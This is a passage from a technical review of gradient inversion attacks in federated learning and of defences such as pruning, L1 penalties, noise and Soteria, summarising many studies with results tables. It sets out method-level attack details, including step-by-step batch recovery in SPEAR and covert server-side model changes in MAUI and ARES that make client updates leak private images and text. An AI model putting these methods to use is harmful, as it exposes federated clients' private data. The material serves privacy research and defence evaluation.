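| | Inverter trained on random words | 91.1 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 |

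Pruning 99 per cent of the BERT gradient lowers the inverter's score by only three points. The classifier has 86 million trainable weights, so 860,000 entries remain, which is a great deal of information about one short sentence. The percentage pruned is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the size of the model is also known.

Wu and colleagues were also suspicious of TAG's perfect score on signs. They checked it and concluded that the modified matching term happened to suit that task better than the one designed for full gradients. It failed almost completely on the other task.

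### How similar the attacker's data has to be

A server may not have data resembling its clients' data, so Wu and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on it. An inverter trained on 5,000 images did nearly as well as one trained on 50,000, and with only 500 it still beat the other attacks on defended gradients. They also split the CIFAR-10 classes in half, giving one half to the clients and the other to the attacker. Adding 250 images from the clients' classes to the attacker's data was enough to keep the inverter ahead, but without any it failed badly.

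An attacker without data similar to the clients' can generate training images from dissimilar ones by converting them into frequencies, measuring the mean and variance of each frequency, and sampling new images at random with the same statistics. An inverter trained with these images had a mean squared error on LeNet of 0.015 without a defence, 0.036 for signs and 0.029 for noise. For 99 per cent pruning the error was 0.045, a PSNR of about 13.5 dB, which is not far above that of a flat image. The generator attack did about as well, at 0.043, but its generator had learned from images like the clients'. The objection that an attacker may lack similar data is still strongest for heavily pruned updates from small models, where the inverter has to fill in more from its training data.

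For text, the attacker can even train without real sentences. Wu and colleagues trained one inverter on strings of random words, matched only for word frequency. Compared with training on real sentences, this lowered accuracy by 20 points on the pruned BERT gradients but raised it by 15 points on the language model. A language model's training labels are the words of the text itself, so its gradient may reveal them quite directly, and training on random strings may make the inverter recover the words from the gradient instead of guessing them from context.

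Chen and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Inversion Transcript*, give their inverter a structure that follows the attacked model's gradient computation in reverse. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changed its PSNR on CIFAR-10 by only 0.01 dB. The PSNR changed more, falling from 20.4 to 17.4 dB, when the attacker's and client's data each covered eight classes but had only six in common. The same mismatch lowered the PSNR of Wu and colleagues' inverter from 19.2 to 15.4 dB.

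Chen and Liu also found that inverters rely mainly on the gradient entries with the largest absolute values. Top-k pruning and an L1 penalty both keep those entries and mostly discard ones that an inverter makes little use of. Dual Gradient Pruning withholds the largest 5 per cent, so it might hinder inverters more, at least until the attacker trains on gradients pruned in the same way. Chen and Liu did not test this in their main experiments, which use noise.

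An inverter also becomes less accurate as the model's weights change, because it learns from the gradients of one set of weights. Chen and Liu trained theirs on one client's model and used it on another's, after each client had trained separately for 20 passes over its own data. The mean squared error rose from 0.010 to 0.017 with 500 images per client and to 0.034 with 10,000. For the best results, the server has to retrain the inverter as the global model changes, which took them a little over two hours each time. After that, reconstructing an image takes a few milliseconds, whereas the searches took about half an hour. The server can therefore use one trained inverter on every client in a round.

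### Searching among a generator's images

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to turn a short list of random numbers, z, into a realistic image. Generative Gradient Leakage, the attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, adjusts z instead of the pixels. Write H(z) for the image that the generator makes, and as before G for the gradient, T for the defence and u for the update. The attacker looks for the z that minimises

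Dist(T(G(H(z))), u) + α · R(z)

R penalises values of z that are unlikely among the random inputs the generator was trained on, since those tend to give unrealistic images. Whatever z the search tries, the generator's output looks more or less like a photograph.

The generator makes the search harder. When Li, Zhang and colleagues followed the slope of this expression on ImageNet photographs, they usually got stuck and recovered little beyond the class, with a PSNR of 2.4 dB. They raised the PSNR to 5.7 dB by switching to an evolution strategy, which draws a set of candidate z values, scores them, and draws the next set closer to the best ones. This strategy also does not need the defence to have useful slopes.

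The attacks targeted a gradient that an untrained ResNet-18 had computed from one image. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the generator was trained on 162,000 other faces from the same collection. For ImageNet, the attacks used BigGAN, a large public generator. The table gives the results for 90 per cent pruning.

| Data | Attack | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, 32 × 32 | Geiping and colleagues | 3.9 dB | 0.80 |
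| | Generative Gradient Leakage | 11.1 dB | 0.16 |
| ImageNet photographs, 224 × 224 | Geiping and colleagues | 5.2 dB | 0.88 |
| | Generative Gradient Leakage | 6.7 dB | 0.52 |

Part of this gap arises because only the new attack builds the pruning into its loss. The generator also limits what the attack can recover. On faces, the attack scored between 10.1 and 11.2 dB against all four defences in the study, including gradient clipping, which only rescales the gradient. Against clipping, the older attack was closer to the original pixels, at 12.7 dB, but the generator's images had better LPIPS.

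When the client used a defence, the attack did not recover the exact face, but it did recover gender, hair style, hair colour, skin colour, head position and background colour. Gender is weak evidence compared with the other attributes, since it was the label the model was learning, and an attacker can usually read the label from the last layer without a generator. On ImageNet the attack recovered the general composition, but it lost a person standing with a Bernese mountain dog, probably because the generator had seen few people in that class. In another case it turned the object to face the wrong way.

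### Matching a small image and cleaning it up

In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues use learned knowledge at a later stage of the attack. The attacker first reconstructs a small version of the image because it has fewer values to recover. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values, while a version at a quarter of the width and height has 3,072. The attacker adjusts the small version, enlarges it by standard interpolation, computes the gradient of the enlarged image and compares it with the update. After 100 rounds, a separate network cleans up the blurry result. This network has learned to restore ImageNet photographs that the attacker blurred, shrank and made noisy.

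Without the clean-up network the images stay distorted, and without the shrinking they are unrecognisable even after 20,000 rounds. Using both lowered the LPIPS from about 0.7 to 0.2 on undefended updates. The setting was harder than in most of these studies, with batches of 16 photographs and five passes of local training, though the model was a small LeNet.

Yue and colleagues tested top-k pruning only at 95 per cent. The reconstructed images they show look similar to the originals, but they report no scores. The experiment shows that 95 per cent pruning can fail, but not how leakage changes as the client prunes more. Rounding each entry to three bits similarly failed to prevent reconstruction. Sending only the signs removed much of the contrast from the reconstructions, but the attackers partly restored it with ordinary image editing. Noise degraded the images gradually. Some outlines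 were still visible when the noise had 100 times the power of the gradient, by which point the model's accuracy had dropped severely.

### Diffusion models and attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks often replace the GAN with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, steer this process with the client's gradient. At each step they estimate the finished image, compute its gradient on the client's model, and shift the image to bring that gradient closer to the client's. Their diffusion model does not need training on images like the client's, which weakens the objection about similar data. *GUIDE* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model as a denoising tool inside an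 existing attack.

These attacks mainly target defences that add noise. *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (2024) reports that noise which completely stopped Zhu and colleagues' attack was not enough to stop one using a diffusion model. The best reconstructions came partway through the process, before the noise in the gradient began to show up in the image, so a real attacker would have to guess when to stop.

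Diffusion models may work less well on sparse updates, because a pruned gradient is incomplete rather than noisy. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, the diffusion attack did much worse on pruned updates than on undefended ones. Meng and colleagues' method compares the guess's gradient with the update as received. To handle pruning, the attacker would also need to prune the guess's gradient at each step, which is an easy change.

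Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also makes updates smaller, by freezing a pretrained model and training small added matrices instead. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, November 2026) presents an attack on vision transformers that clients fine-tune in this way. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses positional embeddings to record where each patch belongs. If those embeddings are frozen, the update contains little information about the arrangement, and attacks tend to return patches in the wrong places.

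Badiya and colleagues have the server specify a model with trainable positional embeddings in almost every layer, so that clients send gradients for them too. Combined with a GAN, this raised PSNR on single CIFAR-10 images from 15.8 to 25.9 dB. On faces, PSNR rose from 11.7 to 19.5 dB, and they report that individual people were identifiable, unlike in the earlier GAN attacks. Shrinking the added matrices to an eighth of their largest size did not remove the advantage. The advantage was much smaller when clients trained for several steps on 16 images, with PSNR of about 13 dB.

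This server is malicious in the sense used here, because it has changed the model in a way that makes updates reveal more. Badiya and colleagues call it honest-but-curious because it follows the protocol and the modified model is as accurate as the original. A client would find it hard to object to the change, since trainable positional embeddings are a reasonable design choice.

Strong noise still stopped this attack. The SSIM fell from 0.79 without a defence to 0.31 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and to 0.03 with 0.1, though stronger noise also lowered the model's accuracy. With clipping alone, the SSIM was 0.77. Badiya and colleagues did not test pruning. Noise of 0.1 barely affected the trained inverters, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the same noise can be large for one model's gradients and small for another's. The inverters were also trained on noisy gradients,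 whereas this attack matches the noisy gradient as received. Badiya and colleagues list adaptive attackers as an open problem.

### Recovered or invented?

Where an L1 penalty or pruning has hidden part of an image, an inverter trained to minimise squared error produces blur, while a generator produces sharp detail that may be false. Suppose a hidden pixel is 0 in half of images like the client's and 0.25 in the other half. The inverter learns to output the average, 0.125, which is off by 0.125 every time. The generator produces a plausible image, so it outputs either 0 or 0.25 and is wrong half the time. Its average squared error is 0.031, twice the inverter's 0.016.

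Yue and colleagues measured something like this trade-off. They took four reconstructions from their staged attack and searched BigGAN for a realistic image close to each one. They then ran an automatic tagger, which lists what it detects in a picture, on the originals and the reconstructions. The tag overlap is the number of tags two pictures share divided by the number that either has.

| Image | PSNR, staged attack | PSNR, after BigGAN | Tag overlap, staged attack | Tag overlap, after BigGAN |
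|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 22.1 dB | 14.9 dB | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Mailbox | 21.3 dB | 14.5 dB | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Robin | 20.8 dB | 15.3 dB | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Butterfly | 21.3 dB | 13.9 dB | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The BigGAN images are further from the originals pixel by pixel, but they share more of the originals' content. Some of that gain may only mean that the tagger works better on clean pictures. Compared with other pictures of the same class, the BigGAN images averaged 7.7 dB and a tag overlap of 0.25, so the class label alone does not explain the match. On ImageNet, Generative Gradient Leakage scored 6.7 dB under pruning, no closer in pixels than an unrelated picture of the right class was in Yue and colleagues' test, although the two studies used different images and sizes.

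An experimenter can make these comparisons because they have the original. A real attacker has only the update, and many images fit a sparse update, so a reconstruction that fits may still be wrong. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) studies this problem more generally and shows that networks that enlarge small images can invent details while staying consistent with the input. To estimate the size of an invented detail, the paper shrinks the enlarged image, makes 50 slightly noisy copies and enlarges each one. The enlarged copies differed much more where the network had invented something. However, the experimenters knew which part of the image to examine, which an attacker would not.

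Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, point out that an attack which recovers a tenth of the records is much less useful if the attacker cannot tell which tenth. People can often judge whether a photograph or a sentence looks plausible, but a generator's output tends to look plausible even when it is wrong. Under 99 per cent pruning, Wu and colleagues' inverter turned "every senator seems to become more corrupt" into "any senator seems to become more corrupt", and nothing in the second sentence reveals the error. Inspection is of little help with tables of numbers, such as income records.

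An earlier check by Vero and others (2023) repeats the attack 10 to 30 times and treats the quarter of the values that vary least as reliable. This can mislead when the attack uses a generator, because a face generator produces two eyes in every run, whatever the update contains. Better tests would be to compare two generators trained on different data, or to run the same attack on an update from another image of the same class. Details that appear in the reconstructions of both images probably came from the generator or the label.

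Diana and colleagues give the attacker a way to certify that a reconstructed record is exact. A malicious server sets the weights of the first layer so that neighbouring neurons divide the possible inputs into thin slices, then uses an algebraic test to tell whether a slice contains exactly one record. If it does, the server can compute that record exactly. The attack requires the client to send one gradient computed on all its data, and it relies on exact ratios between gradient entries. Pruning leaves gaps in those ratios and an L1 penalty distorts them, so the certificate would probably not carry over to a sparse update without changes.

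## Why can a sparse update still be enough to rebuild the data?

A model with a million weights produces an update with a million entries. If the client prunes 99 per cent of them, 10,000 remain, while a 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Each surviving entry gives the attacker one equation that the photograph must satisfy, so there are still more than three equations per pixel value. Top-k pruning leaves the surviving entries unchanged. An L1 penalty over a single step shifts each of them by λ, which the attacker can add back.

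This count fits the results of Wu and colleagues. Their inverter recovered little from the 150 entries left in a pruned LeNet gradient, but it did nearly as well on a pruned BERT gradient, which kept 860,000 entries, as on an intact one. The count may also explain why Huang and colleagues had to prune a ResNet-18 so heavily. That network has about 11 million weights, so even 99.9 per cent pruning leaves 11,000 entries. A client would have to prune 99.97 per cent to leave fewer entries than one image has pixel values.

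Batches tilt the count towards the client. The 10,000 entries outnumber the pixel values of three images but not of four.

### What the count leaves out

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee that an attacker can rebuild the data, because the equations given by an update's entries are neither linear nor independent of one another. Non-linear equations can have several solutions. For example, if an entry equals x(1 − x) for some pixel x, a value of 0.16 fits both x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. Other entries will usually rule out one of the two, but a search that starts from noise can still settle on a wrong solution.

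Many entries also repeat the same information. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, with 300 neurons that each take 3,072 pixel values as input, and the client trains on one image. Pruning 99 per cent of the layer's 921,600 weight entries leaves 9,216. If the neurons' errors are all equal in size, the remaining entries belong to the 31 or so brightest pixels, with one entry per neuron for each pixel. The attacker then has 300 copies of the equation for each of those pixels and no equation for any of the others. Real errors vary, so the remaining entries spread over more pixels, but they still cluster on the bright ones. Late layers have a similar limit. The gradient of a ResNet-18's last layer depends on the image only through 512 features, so its entries can't determine 3,072 pixels however many of them are kept.

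But the count ignores some things that help the attacker. A pruned entry still has a maximum size, which narrows the possible images. Photographs also have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, which is why they compress so well. For text, the unknowns are discrete. A 512-token review drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 8,000 bits to store, which fits in 250 32-bit numbers, though this doesn't show that an attacker can decode the review from 250 particular gradient entries.

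### A lower bound on the attacker's error

In theory, an attacker may reconstruct an image exactly whenever the pruned gradient keeps more entries than the image has pixel values. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* therefore analyses pruning with a little noise added to the entries that the client keeps. It then uses the Bayesian Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result from statistics, to find the smallest average error that any attacker could achieve.

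The bound can be understood from the case of a single pixel x. Suppose an entry of the update equals s·x, where s is the entry's sensitivity, meaning how fast it changes with the pixel. If the client adds noise with variance σ², dividing the noisy entry by s gives x with an error of variance σ²/s². The reciprocal, s²/σ², is the Fisher information that the entry carries about the pixel, and the information from separate entries adds up.

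For an image with d pixel values, let sᵢ be the sensitivity of entry i to all the pixels together. The information in the update is

I = Σ sᵢ²/σ², summed over the entries the client keeps and averaged over images

and every attacker's expected squared error, summed over the pixels, is at least

d² / (I + d·κ)

Here κ measures how sharply the attacker's prior concentrates on particular images, and it is zero if the attacker knows nothing in advance. (The proof calls κ the smallest eigenvalue of the prior's information matrix, but the inequality it relies on needs the largest.)

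Suppose 10,000 entries survive, each with a sensitivity of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Then I is a million, and with κ at zero the bound is a mean squared error of 0.003 per pixel, so no attacker can do better than about 25 dB on average. With a tenth of the noise, the limit rises to 45 dB, where a reconstruction looks perfect. With no noise, I is infinite and the bound is zero, so ordinary pruning, which adds no noise, gets no guarantee.

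Unlike the theorems based on the distance between gradients, this bound holds for an adaptive attacker. But it weakens against an attacker with a good image prior, because natural photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images and κ is then large. According to the paper, the bound is also not tight.

### Choosing which entries to prune

The bound is more useful for deciding which entries to remove. Each entry the client keeps adds sᵢ² to the leak. It also contributes gᵢ², its squared value, to the expected drop in the loss after one small training step. To leak as little as possible for a given drop, the client should remove the entries with the highest ratio of leak to usefulness:

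kᵢ = sᵢ² / gᵢ²

In the paper's theorem, the client prunes the entries with the smallest ratio, but in the proof it keeps those entries and prunes the ones with the largest ratio, which is the version that makes sense.

Top-k pruning is the special case of the ratio rule in which all entries are equally sensitive. Suppose one entry has the value 0.10 and a sensitivity of 1, and another has the value 0.08 and a sensitivity of 0.2. Top-k pruning removes the second, while the ratio rule removes the first because that reduces usefulness more (by 0.0100 instead of 0.0064) but removes 25 times as much information.

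In a fully connected first layer, each gradient entry is an error times a pixel value x. If the error is treated as fixed, the sensitivity is the error itself and kᵢ is 1/x². Because kᵢ doesn't depend on the error, the rule removes the entries for the darkest pixels at every neuron. Top-k pruning keeps a dark pixel's entry at any neuron with a large error. Both rules leave the bright pixels exact.

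By the same reasoning, the client adds noise to entry i with variance proportional to sᵢ/|gᵢ|, so the noise falls mainly on entries that reveal a lot and matter little for training.

Both rules are computationally demanding. Computing every sensitivity exactly for a 32 × 32 image would take roughly 3,000 times the memory of the model, so the client instead shifts the image slightly in ten random directions and measures how each entry changes.

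The MNIST test used an untrained convolutional network of about 120,000 weights and batches of 16 digits. Pruning 80 per cent of the entries by the ratio rule protected the data about as well as ordinary 90 per cent pruning, and the model trained faster. Ordinary 90 per cent pruning leaves about 11,950 entries, slightly fewer than the 12,544 unknown pixel values in a batch. The ratio rule gave similar protection with twice as many entries left. This suggests that the choice of entries matters as much as their number.

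On CIFAR-10, with a network of 2.9 million weights and images attacked in pairs, 70 per cent pruning by ratio gave a better trade-off than ordinary 90 per cent pruning. Tailored noise also did better than uniform noise, because at equal scales it protected about as well and the MNIST model learned faster.

These tests are small. For the trade-off curves, the experimenters measured usefulness by the training loss after five steps on 64 digits or 8 photographs. They used the attack by Geiping and colleagues and do not report adapting it to the pruning. An attacker who compared only the entries left after pruning would probably do better against both rules, and it is unclear whether the ratio rule would keep its advantage.

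### Pruning against random deletion

*Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the minimax error, which is the error the best possible attacker makes on the batch that is hardest to reconstruct. Its model has two layers, m hidden neurons and random weights. B is the batch size, d is the number of input values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the gradient. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

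| Defence | Error that a known attack achieves | Error that no attack can beat |
|---|---|---|
| None | B√(d/m) | σ√(d/m) |
| Dropout of a share p of the neurons | B√(d/((1 − p)m)) | σ√(d/((1 − p)m)) |
| Top-k pruning | unknown | σ√(d/((1 − p̂)m)) |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, which also sets entries of the gradient to zero. Dropping 90 per cent of the neurons has the same effect as making the network ten times narrower, so both errors grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

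For pruning, p̂ is the share of the total squared sensitivity that pruning removes, so the bound again depends on the sensitivities of the pruned entries rather than their number. (Liu and colleagues' wording makes p̂ the share that remains, but the bound would then be infinite when the client prunes nothing.) If the smallest 90 per cent of the entries hold 60 per cent of the squared sensitivity, pruning them raises the minimum error by a factor of only 1.6. On that evidence alone, pruning could be a worse defence than dropout.

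Pruning might still do better, since its cell in the table is empty. The known attack treats the neurons as random draws from a normal distribution. This still holds after dropout, which deletes neurons at random, but not after pruning by size, so the proof fails for pruning. Whether the attack itself also fails is an open question. The lower bounds also share a weakness with the Cramér–Rao bound, because they are all zero when σ is zero.

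Liu and colleagues then tested the defences on a ResNet-18 that had trained for one epoch, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and four attacks. For each defence, they reported the result of the attack that worked best. The table shows the root mean squared error per pixel for batches of four images. A higher error is safer for the client.

| Defence | Error of the best attack | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
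| Random deletion of 90% of entries | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Top-k pruning, 70% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Top-k pruning, 90% | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Top-k pruning, 99% | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.76 |

At 90 per cent, pruning by size protects clearly better than random deletion and raises training loss only slightly more. Liu and colleagues conclude that pruning was the strongest defence they tested. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.27 is no better than that of a flat image in the average colour, which is about 0.25.

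Even with 99 per cent pruned, about 110,000 entries remain for 12,288 pixel values, or about nine equations for each unknown. Either those equations hold too little information about the images, or the attacks failed to use it. The second explanation has some support, because Liu and colleagues do not describe pruning the gradient of the guessed images in any of the four attacks. That step gave Luo and colleagues often recognisable reconstructions of single CIFAR-10 images after 90 per cent pruning. Batches of four are harder to reconstruct than single images, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. One of the four attacks, Robbing the Fed, needs a server that inserts a layer into the model, and Liu and colleagues describe their own attack as needing minimal changes to the model.

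### How ReLU zeros separate a batch

Sparse activations are distinct from sparse updates. They occur when many of the network's neurons output exactly zero for a given image. A model with ReLU units has them even when the client applies no defence and sends a full update, and they can help an attacker separate the images in a batch.

An attacker can have more equations than unknowns and still need extra information to rebuild the data. Suppose a fully connected layer of 200 neurons receives a batch of 20 CIFAR-10 images. Its weight gradient has 614,400 entries. The unknowns are 61,440 pixel values and 4,000 errors, one for each pair of neuron and image, so there are about nine times as many equations as unknowns. But the gradient is a product of two matrices, D·Xᵀ, where D holds the errors and X the images. For any invertible 20 × 20 matrix Q, the matrices D·Q and Q⁻¹·Xᵀ have the same product.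 The weight gradient therefore does not determine the 400 entries of Q, and the bias gradient determines only 20 of them.

Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, use the ReLU zeros to settle the rest. If an image does not activate a neuron, its error there is exactly zero, and in an untrained network that happens for about half of all pairs. The zeros are in D, which the server does not receive. The entry it does receive mixes all 20 images and is almost never zero. For this batch, the attack goes as follows:

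1. Factor the gradient into two matrices L and R of rank 20, using a singular value decomposition. Then D = L·Q and Xᵀ = Q⁻¹·R for some unknown Q.
2. Pick 19 neurons at random and find the vector q for which L·q is zero at all 19.
3. Compute L·q for all 200 neurons. If one of the images activates none of the chosen 19, then q is that image's column of Q, up to a scale factor, and about half of L·q is zero. Otherwise almost none of it is, and the attacker throws q away.
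4. Repeat until there are 20 different columns, set their scales with the bias gradient, and compute the images.
5. Run the images through the layer and check that each one switches off exactly the neurons at which its errors are zero.

A perfect match in the last step tells the attacker that the reconstruction is right, which a search with a generator cannot do.

The older method, which divides a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, recovers an image only if no other image in the batch affects that neuron's gradient. With 20 images, this holds for about one in a million neuron–image pairs. For the same batch, SPEAR needs 19 neurons whose gradients the image does not affect, and in a layer of 200 there are about 100 such neurons for each image. Suitable groups of 19 are plentiful, but a random group is rarely suitable. The number of groups the attacker has to try roughly doubles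 with each extra image and is already about 180,000 at a batch of 16.

The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that does not modify the model and needs neither labels nor prior knowledge of the data. With batches of 20, *SPEAR* recovered 99 of 100 batches exactly on each of four image datasets, in under three minutes a batch, even for photographs of 720 × 720 pixels. The attack by Geiping and colleagues reached 19.6 dB on the same kind of network. With batches of 24 and 200 neurons, SPEAR's success rate fell to 63 per cent because more of the batches needed over two billion tries.

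A rough reconstruction can speed up the search. Dimitrov and colleagues first ran Geiping and colleagues' attack, used its blurry images to guess which neurons each image had switched off, and sampled only from those neurons. This recovered six of ten batches of 100 images exactly, on a layer of 2,000 neurons. The main restriction is that the attack applies only to fully connected layers followed by ReLU. In a convolutional network, it recovers the features entering such a layer, and the attacker has to turn those into images by other means.

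### Finding the zeros with an L1 penalty

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random sampling with an L1 penalty. A correct column q makes L·q unusually sparse, so the attacker can look for it directly by minimising

‖L·q‖₁ over all vectors q of length 1

Fixing the length of q rules out the trivial solution q = 0. Statisticians call this problem sparsely-used dictionary learning. The attacker starts from a million random vectors, takes 500 descent steps from each, and keeps the distinct sparse solutions. The scaling and final selection work as in SPEAR, and the server still does not alter the model. The table shows the share of 100 CIFAR-10 batches that the attack recovered almost perfectly.

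| Neurons in the layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

The last figure rose to 77 per cent with a different optimiser. The largest batch the attack can handle grows with the width of the layer, though a little more slowly. A client who relies on batch size for protection therefore needs to know how wide the model's fully connected layers are.

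Both attacks would work better if activations were sparser. If images left 80 per cent of the neurons inactive instead of half, the chance that a given image activates none of 19 random neurons would rise from about one in 500,000 to one in 70. A penalty that makes activations sparse could therefore help this kind of attacker, even though the same penalty applied to the update removes entries the attacker needs.

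### A server that trains for sparse activations

*MAUI* (Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method for federated transfer learning, in which the server trains a model on public data and the clients then fine-tune only the last layers (the classification head). The update covers only the head, so it includes no layer that takes pixels as input. Gradient matching works poorly in this setting.

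The server first replaces the head with a block of two fully connected layers and a ReLU between them. It then trains the block on public data with the usual classification loss plus two extra terms:

- an L1 penalty on the activations, which pushes each neuron to respond to as few images as possible
- the average of log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a neuron's value before the ReLU, which stops the neurons from going silent altogether

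Training starts with the extra terms alone and gradually shifts to classification. The aim is to make each neuron respond to only one image in a batch, so that the division returns that image's features exactly. To turn these features back into pictures, the server also trains the earlier layers to resist small, deliberate changes to the input. In such a network, images that look different have clearly different features, so a search for an image with matching features rarely ends at the wrong picture.

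The server could extract features for 26 to 37 per cent of the images in a batch of 512, depending on the network, and for about 80 per cent in a batch of 8 on the CIFAR-10 models. The reconstructions were good for this setting. On ImageNet photographs in batches of 8, Dabholkar and colleagues reached 24.0 dB with a VGG-11 and 18.8 dB with a vision transformer, compared with 11.6 and 10.3 dB for an earlier feature-based attack.

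The server in this attack is malicious, but a client would have trouble noticing. Dabholkar and colleagues scored how varied each layer's values are, from 0 to 1. Layers designed by hand to leak, which have rows of identical weights, scored below 0.5, while normally trained layers scored above 0.99. The new head looked normal because the server had trained it. Replacing a head before fine-tuning is also common practice. The attack needs a large public dataset that resembles the clients' data, although a model trained on ImageNet also worked on celebrity faces.

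### Sparse choices among sentences

For text, Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, exploit sparsity of yet another sort. The gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its sentences. If the attacker has a long list of candidate sentences, only a few of them contributed, and finding those few is a sparse selection problem. The server is honest but curious and proceeds in three stages:

1. Score every word in the vocabulary by how well its embedding fits the gradient of the first attention layer, and keep a few thousand.
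2. Build whole sentences from these words, using the gradient of the second attention layer and the language model's own sense of what is fluent.
3. Compute each candidate's gradient and pick the one that lines up best with the update. Fit its weight, subtract it, and pick the candidate that lines up best with what is left, until there are as many sentences as the batch contains.

Li and Li tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, using film reviews of up to 512 tokens. They scored the recovered text out of 100 by its overlap with the original wording. In batches of 16, their attack scored 76, while DAGER, the strongest earlier method, scored 32. Both were almost perfect at a batch size of one, so DAGER's weakness is the mixing of texts, not their length. Their attack recovered some meaningful text even from batches of 128. Removing its third stage weakened it more than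 removing any other part.

### When the update is sparse as well

All the attacks that exploit sparse activations or sparse choices were designed for a full update. Each would lose something different if the update were pruned, or if it were shrunk by an L1 penalty, even after the attacker added λ back. The table includes *ARES*, which also works from activations but treats the image itself as sparse.

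| Attack | What has to be sparse | Does the server alter the model? | What a sparse update would take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR, SPEAR++ | The neurons that each image activates | No | The exact product structure of the gradient |
| MAUI | The neurons that each image activates | Yes, the weights and usually the head | Some of each image's features |
| SOMP | The candidate sentences that are really in the batch | No | A reliable test of which words occur |
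| ARES | The image, in a suitable description | Yes, the weights and biases | Some of each image's activations |

SPEAR depends on the gradient having rank 20 for a batch of 20, and deleting entries destroys that low rank. An attacker could try to fill in the missing entries, since a low-rank matrix has far fewer degrees of freedom than entries. With 200 neurons, 3,072 pixel values and 20 images, the gradient has 65,040 degrees of freedom. Pruning 90 per cent of its entries leaves 61,440, which is slightly too few, while pruning 80 per cent leaves nearly twice as many as needed. With 4,000 neurons, even 98 per cent pruning leaves enough. However, filling in a matrix normally works best when the missing entries are random, and pruning removes the smallest ones.

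Lighter pruning may not require that repair. *SPEAR++* still recovered 75 per cent of batches of 20 with good quality after the client added noise about as large as the median gradient entry. Pruning the smaller half of the entries changes each of them by at most the median and leaves the rest unchanged, so it disturbs the gradient less than that noise does. But the disturbance from pruning is not random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

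Li and Li warn that a compressed gradient could make their first stage discard words that do occur, which later stages cannot recover. Their third stage should be more robust, because the entries that survive pruning are still the exact average of the sentences' gradients, so the attacker can compare candidates on those entries alone.

ARES is the only attack here with a reported test on sparse updates. Its malicious server does not change the model's architecture, which a client might check. It uses the biases of a fully connected layer already in the model as cut-offs to separate the images, as in the design by Fowl and others. The division then recovers the layer's input activations for a single image.

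These activations are often too few to determine the image. In a network made only of fully connected layers, the image may have many times more pixel values than the layer has inputs, and ReLU has set some of those inputs to zero. Sparse activations make ARES's task harder, although SPEAR depends on them. ARES compensates for the missing information by assuming that the image has a sparse description, as photographs and sound recordings do when expressed in terms of frequencies, for example. It treats the ReLU as a scaled linear step plus some noise, then uses the lasso, with its L1 penalty, to find the sparsest description that fits the activations.

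The paper reports that its attack reaches up to seven times the PSNR of earlier attacks, on image, text and audio data, and remains effective when clients send only the largest entries of their gradients. This is plausible because the division needs only the bias entry and whichever weight entries remain. The attacker loses one activation for each pruned weight entry, but the lasso was designed for problems with fewer measurements than unknowns. The paper does not test an L1 penalty on the update in place of pruning.

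## Do penalties on features or random layers protect better?

An attacker who knows that a client pruned its update, or trained with an L1 penalty on it, can read the mask from the zeros and work with the remaining entries. Some defences therefore act earlier, while the client is computing its gradient. They alter the model's activations (features), put a random layer inside the model, or add a loss term meant to make the data harder to recover. None of them puts an L1 penalty on the update. Most looked far stronger than pruning in their designers' own tests. Where researchers have since adapted an attack to these defences, most have done no better than pruning, and one left clients worse off than no defence at all.

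### Soteria

Sun, Li and colleagues proposed Soteria in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*. They had found that gradient matching could rebuild CIFAR-10 images from features inferred from the fully connected layers, but not from the gradients of the convolutional layers alone. They concluded that protecting the features entering one fully connected layer was enough.

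Write r for those features, r′ for an altered version, X for the client's image and X′ for the image an attacker would rebuild from r′. The client looks for the r′ that solves

maximise ‖X − X′‖₂ subject to ‖r − r′‖₀ ≤ ε

The constraint lets the client change at most ε features. To choose them, Sun and colleagues assume that the features determine the image, so that a change in one corresponds to a known change in the other. Each feature's score is roughly its value divided by how fast it changes with the image, and the client sets the ε features with the highest scores to zero. Suppose one feature has the value 2 and changes by 0.5 when the image moves by one unit, and another has the value 1 and changes by 0.1. An attacker who believes the first is zero misplaces the image by 4 units, and one who believes the second is zero misplaces it by 10, so if ε is 1, the client sets the second to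 zero.

The gradient of the defended layer is the product of the layer's errors and its input features. In this product, the client replaces the true features r with r′, which zeroes one column of the gradient for every deleted feature. It computes the loss and every other layer's gradient from r. Soteria is therefore a kind of pruning confined to one layer.

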